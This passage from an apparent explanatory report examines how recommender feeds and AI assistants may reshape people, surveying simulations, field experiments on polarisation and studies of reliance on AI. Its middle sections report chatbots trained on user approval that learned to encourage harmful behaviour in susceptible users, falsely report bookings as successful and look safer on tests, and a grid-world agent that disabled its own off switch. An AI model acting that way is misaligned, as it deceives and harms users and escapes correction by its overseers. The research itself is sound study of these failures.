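| By users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By their initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By the preferences a random feed would have produced | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

A company that measures only current engagement would rate the planning feed best. By users' original standards, its recommendations had slightly negative value. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent. The short-sighted feed also pushed users towards the same preferences as the planning feed, though less strongly.

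Both simulations show that a learning system can find a way to gain from changing people if one exists. The researchers built one into each simulation, so the results don't establish that one exists for real users. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a planning system would act on the incentive to change people.

### Whether real feeds look ahead

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that feeds had traditionally optimised for the short term, but that companies were increasingly optimising long-term engagement, and they pointed to work by YouTube and Meta. Facebook has also experimented with reinforcement learning to decide when to send notifications. This is evidence that some companies wanted their systems to optimise over longer periods, but it doesn't establish how long those periods are, or that the systems have learned to change anyone's preferences.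 Changing a person's tastes is hard, and it might increase engagement far less than predicting their existing tastes more accurately.

Looking ahead can also make a feed less harmful. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give clickbait as an example. A misleading headline wins a click now but makes the user trust the feed less. A system that counts only the next click will choose that headline, whereas one that looks further ahead will avoid it. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

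A longer horizon gives a system time to influence people in ways that take many steps, and to make up for any reward it loses in doing so. But it also makes later damage count in the system's calculation. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon reliably removes the incentive to influence people.

A short-sighted feed can hook people by accident. Suppose the feed in the invented example shows outrage once in every 20 items, only to keep its data up to date. Each item then has a 0.5 per cent chance of hooking the user, and after 200 items about 63 per cent of users are hooked. The feed will now show them outrage because they click on it. The change in these users is a side effect, because the feed did not originally show them outrage to gain more clicks later.

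A feed can also serve people badly without changing them. People can click mindlessly, as Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2024) point out, so clicks can be a poor proxy for preferences even if the feed does no planning.

### How testing can do the work of planning

Companies often run A/B tests, in which they give two versions of a product to different groups of users and keep the version with better results. Suppose the company in the invented example tests two rankings that involve no planning, one that always shows varied items and one that always shows outrage.

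| Items shown to each user | Average clicks with varied items | Average clicks with outrage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 2.45 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.06 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 5.74 |
| 30 | 15.00 | 22.21 |

The outrage ranking wins any test that shows each user at least six items. The company keeps the winner and so selects a system that hooks people, even if nobody there knows why it won. If the chance of hooking the user were 1 in 1,000, the outrage ranking would pull ahead after about 465 items, which a heavy user might get through in days.

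Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found a similar effect in learning systems. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own data, for example by altering its users. An incentive to cause such a shift is hidden if the algorithm behaves as though the incentive didn't exist.

In one of Krueger and colleagues' tests, a program plays a game against its own previous move. Acting selfishly earns half a point more in the current round but a full point less in the next. A program that learns only from the current round should always act selfishly, and nearly all such programs did when trained in the ordinary way. The researchers then trained many programs in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. In large groups, this selection revealed a hidden incentive to improve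 later rounds. Programs often began to give up points in the current round for the sake of later ones, although each still learned only from the current round.

They also simulated a news feed in which showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. Selecting among 20 systems made their predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests more and made the mix of users shift faster. These effects appeared only once the systems were more than 60 per cent accurate, so weak systems may give a false impression of safety. Moving each system between different groups of users, so that it couldn't benefit from its own earlier influence, worked in the simple tests but not in the news feed.

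A/B tests, which Krueger and colleagues did not study, are a weaker form of selection. A company usually compares only a few designs, so a ranking that promotes outrage can win only if someone proposes it. Effects that appear after a test ends also can't influence its result. Even so, programming a feed to optimise only for immediate results is not enough to make it safe if the company chooses among feeds by their long-term results.

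### Chatbots that learned to please

The clearest demonstration involves language models, which are much closer to the systems that worry classical AI safety researchers than feeds are. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users.

In one setting, simulated users described a harmful desire, such as taking drugs, to a chatbot acting as a therapist. Some rewarded encouragement, while the rest rewarded good advice. Even when only 2 per cent rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and encourage them, while still advising everyone else properly. In another, a chatbot that got an error when booking a ticket learned to say the booking had succeeded, because users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see what had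 happened.

Safeguards only partly worked. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather at their destination. Adding ordinary safety training did little to stop harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it made the chatbots look safer on standard tests of toxicity and flattery.

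None of this required long-range planning, since the conversations lasted only one or two turns. When Williams and colleagues trained chatbots over as many as ten turns, the training became unstable and did not make them much more harmful. Another language model played the users, so the experiment can't show how often real people would reward such behaviour. But it supports Carlsmith's worry that training against visible misconduct may teach a system to misbehave in ways that are harder to detect.

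### Whether the flaw would grow with ability

A flaw in a feed or a small chatbot might stay minor. The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised this doubt about Christiano's scenario, in which society becomes able to pursue only what it can measure. Suppose a police AI has to keep reported crime low for years. It would have to stop surveys and journalists from revealing the true figures and overcome people's creative attempts to oppose it, which Ngo thought would take reasoning about as general as a person's. But people could probably teach such a general system a vaguer and better goal, as they do with each other. If it deceived them instead, it would be an ordinary case of misaligned AI rather than a separate problem with narrow systems.

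Ngo suggested that Facebook's news feed steers society towards polarisation in a weak sense, without being an agent. Christiano replied that it does so about as much as a toaster steers the world towards toast. If polarisation is a side effect of showing people what they click on, improving the feed won't necessarily make it better at polarising them. He thought A/B testing was much closer to real steering, because a company that ran larger and longer tests would push the future towards whatever it measured.

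They also disagreed about what training would teach more capable systems. Christiano expected developers to train AI for longer tasks because those are the most useful. He feared that a system which had learned to earn good ratings over weeks might pursue them over years. Ngo thought a system was more likely to learn to follow instructions, because it receives instructions directly and is bad at fooling people early in training. He added that people can study a system in use far more thoroughly than they can check each training example. Christiano replied that developers would then train systems to do well in those studies too.

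Developers have since moved towards longer tasks, as Christiano expected. The chatbots in the experiment by Williams and colleagues also fit his concern, because they learned to pursue approval despite their earlier safety training. But the researchers rewarded approval even when it conflicted with good advice, so the experiment doesn't show what a system would learn if following instructions and earning approval nearly always went together, which is the case Ngo had in mind.

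### Penalising side effects

If an incomplete objective causes both problems, a general penalty for side effects might reduce both. One of the best-developed proposals is attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, designed for cases where nobody can list every possible side effect. It penalises an AI for changing how well it could achieve a set of other goals, which can be random. The AI maximises an adjusted reward:

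Adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in situation s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Each Qᵢ measures how well the AI could achieve one of the other goals from then on. The first sum adds up how much the action changes these abilities, and dividing by the second sum expresses the change as a share of the total. The designer chooses λ, which sets the size of the penalty.

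Suppose a cleaning robot has three other goals, with values of 10, 6 and 4 if it does nothing. Breaking a vase would reduce the first to 5, because that goal involves vases. The total change is 5 out of 20, or 0.25. If λ is 0.67, the penalty is 0.67 × 0.25, or about 0.17. This is more than the 0.05 the robot would gain by taking a shorter route, so it won't break the vase.

The comparison with doing nothing prevents some odd behaviour, because a comparison with the starting situation would penalise the robot whenever the hands of a clock moved. The formula counts gains in ability as well as losses, because a robot that avoids being switched off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. This makes the penalty relevant to superintelligence, where the main worry is resistance to correction.

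Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds, where an agent had to reach its target without, for example, pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner. Five random goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour. But the simplest version still disabled its own off switch, because it looked only one step ahead and most of the benefit of staying on came later. A high λ made the agent so cautious that it never reached its target. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tries to solve this last problem by adjusting λ while the system is in use, with a mathematical guarantee on how often bad outcomes occur in the long run.

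A penalty on each system can still miss harm that many systems cause together. If their effects simply add up, each system is penalised for its own share, and a large enough λ can restrain them all. This fails when the harm has a threshold. The local newspaper in the earlier example survives as long as at least 8,000 of the city's 10,000 residents subscribe. Suppose every resident's AI assistant has the penalty and is about to cancel the subscription. Each assistant compares cancelling with doing nothing. The paper will close either way, because the other 9,999 are cancelling, so the penalty for losing the paper is zero. The penalty is also zero if only one assistant cancels, because the paper survives. Only an assistant that takes the number of subscribers from 8,000 to 7,999 would be penalised for the closure.

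An institution that can see all the systems would have to measure and limit the combined effect instead. Better design of each assistant can't replace this work.

### Judging harm after preferences have changed

People usually agree that a broken vase is a loss, but a changed preference is harder to judge because the person who objected to the change may later be glad of it.

In an example from Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want them, so the first has a value of −100 to him, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later one at +100. The total is positive by the third. Bob's original self would be horrified at the change, but his new self would be just as unhappy if the AI stopped.

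Carroll and colleagues examined eight rules for deciding whose preferences the AI should serve.

| Whose preferences count | What the rule does with Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Those he has at each moment | Converts him | Later approval can outweigh any initial objection |
| Those he has at the end | Converts him, even in a single step | The AI can manufacture its own approval |
| Those he had at the start | Leaves him alone | It would keep a Bob who began as a conspiracy theorist from changing his mind |
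| Those he would have developed without the AI | Leaves him alone | The AI can't help him develop better ones |
| Those he has at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | Leaves him alone | It may rule out almost any useful action |
| Those he has now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | It would still show him clickbait |
| Those of a "correct" self | Depends on the self chosen | Someone has to decide which self is correct |
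| Those of every self he could become | Leaves him alone | Often the only acceptable action is to do nothing |

Respecting a person's original wishes can also make them miserable. The paper adapts a case from Parfit in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. An AI that served only his initial preferences would encourage him to become a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he was.

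The mathematics doesn't determine which rule is right. Suppose Bob is a child who dreads piano lessons but would love playing once he had started. The numbers could be the same, yet many people would want the AI to persuade him. The cases differ in whether the new preference is worth having and whether the persuasion is legitimate, which the equations don't represent.

Learning more about people would not solve the problem, because Carroll and colleagues already assume that the AI knows all of Bob's possible preferences. The problem also affects Russell's proposal for advanced AI, which is to build machines that are uncertain about the true objective and therefore defer to people. A machine that learns what people want from their behaviour still needs a rule for cases where it has changed what they want. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, since people often help each other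 acceptably without having solved this problem.

### How much of the cause is shared

Russell is right that a feed and a misaligned superintelligence can both have an objective that leaves out something people care about. Both may also score better on that objective by changing the people whose responses they depend on. The chatbot experiment found the same kind of failure in a general-purpose language model, so the comparison is more than an analogy.

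A superintelligence would be so hard to deal with because it could resist being changed. A feed can't do that, even when its users are hooked. TikTok, for example, suspended the rewards in TikTok Lite. If a harmful feed stays in use for years, the more likely reason is that its owner profits from it.

The shared flaw also explains only part of algorithmic reorganisation. Robodebt's program did not learn, and Uber's pricing software seems to do what Uber wants. Better alignment methods could help a company fix a feed that manipulates people by accident, but they wouldn't stop a company that was content with the results.

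## What experiments on social media feeds show

A field experiment, unlike a simulation, can test Russell's claim that feeds make real people more extreme. Researchers randomly divide volunteers into groups, change one group's feed and compare the groups afterwards. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck is probably due to the change in the feed.

Many of these experiments measure affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political party than towards the other one. Researchers often ask people to rate both feelings on a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They report effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people differ from one another. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.03 standard deviations moves someone from the middle of the population to just ahead of 51 per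 cent of it, while an effect of 0.5 moves them ahead of 69 per cent.

### The 2020 election experiments

Around the 2020 US presidential election, university researchers worked with Meta to run unusually large experiments on Facebook and Instagram. They recruited nearly 200,000 volunteers through invitations in their feeds, according to *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* from Stanford Graduate School of Business.

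Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave some volunteers a chronological (newest-first) feed for three months. These users spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. On Facebook they saw about half as much uncivil content, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds, as Iyer (2023) explains in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Their affective polarisation, views on issues, knowledge of the election and turnout did not measurably change. Other teams in the project removed reshared posts, or cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third, and also found no measurable effect on polarisation.

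In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) tested a more drastic change by paying people to stay off the platform. Their sample included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. About a quarter received $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election, and the rest received $25 to do so for only the first week.

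Leaving Facebook reduced affective polarisation by 0.031 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram by 0.030. Neither result was statistically significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. Affective polarisation in the United States has grown by about 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, so even if the Facebook effect was real, it would reverse only about a year and a half of that growth.

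People who left Facebook became worse at telling real news events from invented ones. The drop was 0.098 standard deviations, a little under a fifth of the gap between people with and without a college degree. They may also have become slightly better at rejecting misinformation, though that result was not significant. Facebook therefore seems to have informed its users about the news but may have misled them on some points, so it is hard to say whether it damaged their political judgement.

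Leaving the platforms also made people a little happier. In Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink (2025), *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, deactivating Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and deactivating Instagram improved it by 0.041.

These averages come from an unusual group. Meta showed the invitation to 10.6 million Facebook users, and only about 1 in 530 ended up in the main sample. The researchers weighted their results to resemble the wider population of users, but the people who find Facebook hardest to give up may have refused the $150, and nobody knows how they would have reacted.

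### The dispute over Meta's temporary changes

Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with Facebook's usual algorithm, but Meta changed that algorithm during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to limit false claims of voter fraud. Using other data from Meta, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent during a period that overlapped the experiment.

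The emergency measures could account for much of the algorithm's apparent advantage. Guess and colleagues found 41 per cent less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed, or 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the measures had lowered that number by 24 per cent, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 78. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and the measures did not cover the whole experiment.

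It is harder to tell whether the measures also affected the results on polarisation. If the algorithm was unusually mild during the experiments, they might have missed harm that it ordinarily does. This objection applies less to the deactivation experiment, which was almost over by election day, when the drop that Bagchi and colleagues measured began.

Critics also object to how much Meta controlled. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* argues that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. Meta could not block publication, and the lead academics had the final say over the analysis. The project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, called the studies rigorous but concluded that Meta had still "set the agenda".

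### What engagement ranking promotes

A feed can show people things they don't want without changing their opinions. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. It compared the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user with the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. The users judged all the posts in random order.

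In an earlier version of Milli and colleagues' paper, 62 per cent of the political posts the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent of those in the chronological set. Hostility to the other side appeared in 46 per cent of the algorithm's political posts and 38 per cent of the chronological ones. Users felt an average of 0.17 standard deviations worse about their opponents after reading a political post the algorithm chose. This was an immediate reaction and may have faded quickly.

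Users liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall, but they liked its political posts less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so engagement was a poor proxy for what users said they wanted to see, at least in politics. Stanford University (2026) reports a similar finding from a newer study of X (formerly Twitter). Users engaged more with posts they disagreed with, so the feed drifted away from their values.

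Asking people what they want would solve only part of the problem. When Milli and colleagues reordered posts by users' stated preferences, hostile posts became rarer, but mainly because users had rejected attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Posts from users' political opponents made up 16 per cent of the political posts shown by the original algorithm, compared with 11 per cent in the chronological feed, so the algorithm did not confine users to people they agreed with.

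### Showing people less hostility

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, changed the amount of hostility in people's X feeds. They wrote a browser extension that reordered the feed as it loaded, so they did not need X's help. Tucker and Allen (2025) note in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* that platforms rarely cooperate with such research.

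A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as support for political violence or hostility to the other party, and flagged posts with at least four of them. The study followed 1,256 users for ten days in the summer of 2024 and left their feeds unchanged for the first three. The extension then moved flagged posts far down the feed for some users, which cut their exposure to those posts by 91 per cent. These users became 2.1 points warmer towards the opposing party than a comparison group. Other users saw 23 per cent more flagged posts and became 2.5 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to roughly three years of the long-term rise in polarisation.

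The estimates are imprecise, and the gain in warmth could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 points. Oddly, adding about 11 hostile posts a day had at least as much effect as pushing down about 85, although the wide margins of error could explain this. Anger and sadness changed while people were using the feed, but the researchers found no significant difference in emotions in the survey afterwards.

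A longer experiment found no sign that such effects keep growing. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 election. Some promoted compassionate or thoughtful posts, and one added reliable news. On average, the gap between users' feelings towards their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100. The effect on the full polarisation index was 0.027 standard deviations.

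The two experiments changed different things and measured warmth differently, but if the influence of feeds built up steadily, six months might be expected to have a much larger effect than one week. Stray and colleagues probably underestimated the effect, though, because their extension worked only on desktop computers and most people use social media on their phones.

The trial found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for political violence, and users reported slightly worse experiences. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day, while time on X rose by 0.32 minutes. A company might therefore be able to make its feed a little less divisive while losing almost no user time. Northwestern University (2026) describes another two-month trial in which a feed that limited the influence of extreme users reduced exposure to toxic posts without making the platform less enjoyable.

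### Whether switching the algorithm off undoes its effect

The Meta experiment removed the algorithmic feed from people who were already using it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also examines what happens when people start using one. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, and the rest the algorithmic one.

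| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on | Effect of switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Finds the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Does not have a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

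The figures are in percentage points. For example, 25.2 per cent of people who switched to the algorithmic feed found the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were.

Across all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the middle of the population to being more conservative than about 55 per cent of it. Switching it off moved people 0.017 standard deviations in the same direction, an effect indistinguishable from zero. The second estimate is precise enough to rule out a reversal as large as the original shift.

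Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to whom people follow. The algorithm showed more posts from conservatives and political activists, and less than half as many from news organisations. Some users began following conservative activists. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so those activists would still appear after the user turned the algorithm off. But the data on followed accounts are limited. Only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed shared them, and the 3.7-point difference in following amounts to about ten people.

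The experiment also did not switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people. Those who switched it off had already been using it, and nobody had measured their opinions before they started. People who choose a chronological feed may also be easier for an algorithm to influence. Those in the experiment were older and better educated on average. Adjusting for such differences did not change the result, but they may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. A lasting effect is a good explanation of the results, but a direct test would need to follow the same users through both changes.

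Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that these deeper loyalties may take much longer than a few weeks to shift, but the experiment provides no evidence for this. The conservative shift may be specific to X in 2023, since another owner's algorithm could favour different content.

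The follow mechanism could explain why Guess and colleagues found no political effect when they removed Facebook's algorithm. It can't explain the small effects of deactivation, because people who left Facebook also stopped seeing the accounts they followed. Any influence Facebook had on their feelings about the parties must therefore have been small, been duplicated by other sources, or persisted through five weeks without the platform.

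### What trials of individuals cannot see

All these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people without changing the society around them. Someone who left Facebook in 2020 still talked to friends who used it and heard politicians who campaigned on it. People with a chronological feed still saw posts that their friends had discovered through the algorithm. Experiments that compare individuals will miss any effects a feed has indirectly on the comparison group or on what everyone reads.

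Journalists and politicians may matter most here. When the imagined city's newsrooms choose stories that spread on social media, people who never use it read those stories too. A chronological feed would also contain them, because it shows the newest posts from the same newspapers. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison will understate the algorithm's influence if writers have adapted to it in this way.

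Economists call such changes general equilibrium effects because they appear only after everyone has adjusted to everyone else. Stray and colleagues expect them to increase the impact of better ranking, because people who are less polarised share less polarising posts, but they didn't test this. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) comes closer to testing such effects, with a controlled experiment on the loop between rankings and audiences. Personalised rankings that rewarded engagement made audiences more polarised and increased the consumption of extreme content. This shows that a loop can do harm under controlled conditions, but a real society has many other influences.

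Short trials also can't show what happens over decades. Matthew Gentzkow, who co-led the deactivation study, says in SIEPR's *Facebook went away. Political divides didn't budge* that the platforms may have contributed to polarisation in the past even if using them just before the 2020 election had little effect. Someone whose opinions formed over ten years on Facebook might not change them after five weeks away from it.

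The month in which a trial runs can also affect its result. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) used simulations to estimate that a chronological feed would increase engagement in about a third of the months studied. Gauthier and colleagues, whose experiment lasted seven weeks, had found the algorithmic feed more engaging.

### How a small effect could be part of a large one

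A small change in individuals can have large consequences when an outcome is close. Leaving Facebook may have reduced Trump's share of the two-party vote among participants by 1.16 percentage points, although the result fell just short of the researchers' standard for significance. If an effect of that size were real and applied to every voter, it could reverse a 50.5 to 49.5 election even though most people would vote as before.

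Experiments could also miss a large effect because everyone shares it. The next table uses invented polarisation scores for the city, where residents would average 50 if the feed had never existed. In every case, using the feed adds 1 point to a person's score. The cases differ in how the feed has changed newspapers and politicians, and those changes affect users and non-users equally.

| Effect through newspapers and politicians | Average score of people who use the feed | Average score of people who leave it for the trial | Effect the trial measures | Feed's full effect on users |
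|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 8 points | 59 | 58 | 1 | 9 |
| None | 51 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Removes 3 points | 48 | 47 | 1 | −2 |

A trial would give the same result in all three cities, so it could neither refute nor support the claim that the feed has the large hidden effect. The result is equally compatible with a feed that has no hidden effect, or one that does some good by making politicians easier to hold to account.

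Evidence for a hidden effect has to come from other kinds of study. Researchers could compare towns that gained access to a platform at different times, examine how newspapers changed their headlines, or assign a new ranking to whole communities instead of individuals. The rise in American polarisation that Allcott and colleagues cite began in 1978, more than 25 years before Facebook existed. Feeds can't have started that rise, though they may have sped it up, and the timing makes it hard to blame them for most of it.

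### What this means for algorithmic reorganisation

The experiments support a modest version of the claim that algorithms are reorganising human life. Ranking strongly affects what people see and how long they look at it, and it can affect whom they follow. Its effects on political attitudes are much smaller, usually a few points on a 100-point scale, and some large experiments found no effect.

The experiments give little support to Russell's stronger claim, that feeds have made users more extreme on a large scale. Hostile posts can make people dislike their opponents somewhat more, and X's algorithm moved some opinions to the right. But the experiments on existing algorithms did not find that switching them on or off changed affective polarisation, and none showed that a feed had made its users easier to predict. The theoretical incentive to change people may exist but have little effect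 in practice.

The experiments provide the least evidence about how algorithms reorganise institutions. A newsroom that chooses stories to suit the algorithm could change public life even if the order of posts has little effect on any reader's opinions. Showing this would require evidence about newsrooms, much as the studies of Uber and Robodebt examined how an organisation treated people.

The results also suggest that turning an algorithm off may not undo its effects. If Gauthier and colleagues are right about why views persisted on X, the feed without profiling that EU law requires will do less for long-time users of the algorithm than for new users. Existing users might also need an easy way to review the accounts they began following because the algorithm recommended them.

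## What studies of reliance on AI assistants show

Social media feeds determine what people see, while AI assistants mostly respond to requests, such as to check facts, write apologies or keep someone company. If people hand over enough of their judgement, skills and relationships in this way, assistants could reorganise life more deeply than feeds have.

### Telling harmful dependence from useful delegation

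Relying on a tool is not harmful in itself. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but can still get where they want to go with satellite navigation.

A simple way to test whether reliance on an AI assistant is harmful is to check whether the person would endorse it on reflection, knowing its effects, and whether they could resume the task themselves if the assistant failed.

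| | Could resume the task | Could not resume it |
|---|---|---|
| Would endorse the reliance | A scientist who has AI format a list of references | A driver who can't find the way without satellite navigation |
| Would not endorse it | Someone who sends an AI-written message and regrets it | A student who wanted to learn algebra but let AI do the homework |

The scientist's delegation is useful, but the student has become dependent in a harmful way. The driver's dependence is acceptable as long as the navigation works. The regretted message may damage a friendship, but its sender can still write the next one without help.

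People can misjudge both how well they perform without an AI assistant and whether they should rely on one. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had received AI help with a game showed no reliable advantage when they later played without it, but they rated their own success higher than people who had never had help rated theirs. Someone misled by an assistant may also endorse relying on it because of the false belief they now hold, much as Bob in the earlier example approves of his conspiracy theories once he has been converted to them.

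### What people let Claude decide

Sharma and colleagues did the first large-scale study of how people hand over judgement to an AI assistant. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their values.

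Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince them that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure them into putting economic needs above conservation, against their own values. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates their position.

A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They used Claude models to screen 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and rate the relevant ones from "none" to "severe". A conversation had severe potential to distort beliefs if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion.

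| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
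| The same, in conversations about software | Below 1% |

Severe cases were rare, but at the same rate a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. In some severe cases, Claude agreed with users that strangers were conspiring against them. Other users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". Most users who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret.

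To study change over time, the researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics doesn't fully explain the increase. But different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

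Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Approval was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but above average when they showed signs of having adopted false beliefs. A company that trained an assistant on such ratings could accidentally reward disempowering behaviour, as Williams and colleagues did deliberately with simulated users. In a test with 360 artificial conversations, Anthropic's scoring model for training neither encouraged nor discouraged this behaviour much.

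The rates of severe cases are imprecise. More than 95 per cent of Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale a moderate case rated as severe would still meet that standard. Even a few such errors could considerably change a rate as low as 0.076 per cent. The study also covers only one company's assistant and does not compare it with friends or internet forums, which can also confirm a delusion.

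### Doctors after routine use of AI

Colonoscopy is one of the few areas where researchers can measure a professional skill before and after people start relying on AI. Doctors use it to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of four Polish centres that had introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the three months before the centres introduced AI, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without AI.

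The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI, so different patients or a seasonal change might explain some of the fall in detection. The Hospitalist reports that detection fell further in centres with higher starting rates, although the researchers had expected experienced clinicians to be less affected. But centres with unusually high starting rates tend to show larger falls by chance alone.

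In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
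| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. After the doctors stopped using it, neither group was measurably better or worse than at the start. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed no more than 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, so the result for that group is uncertain. For experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in the Polish study.

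The Norwegian trial therefore weakens the case that using AI erodes doctors' skills, but does not refute it. Hospitals have good reason to keep testing how well doctors perform without AI, because a doctor whose skill has declined may not notice.

### Why some students learn more and others less

Researchers have run many more experiments on students. Deming (2026), in *The education of an AI skeptic*, reviewed 75 studies of AI in education and judged 49 broadly positive, 16 mixed or neutral, and 10 negative. The proportions were similar among the 14 studies whose researchers had clearly published their plans in advance, so selective publication probably doesn't explain the positive results. Deming had been pessimistic in January 2026, when few good studies existed.

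*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial with 7,200 students in 55 classes. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and the researchers randomly decided which classes would get them first. Scores in exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move a middle-ranked student ahead of about 63 per cent of the class. The true effect could plausibly be from 0.06 to 0.59. Most of the instructors had students attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before they saw an answer, but the trial can't show which designs worked best. Nearly all the courses were in applied science and mathematics.

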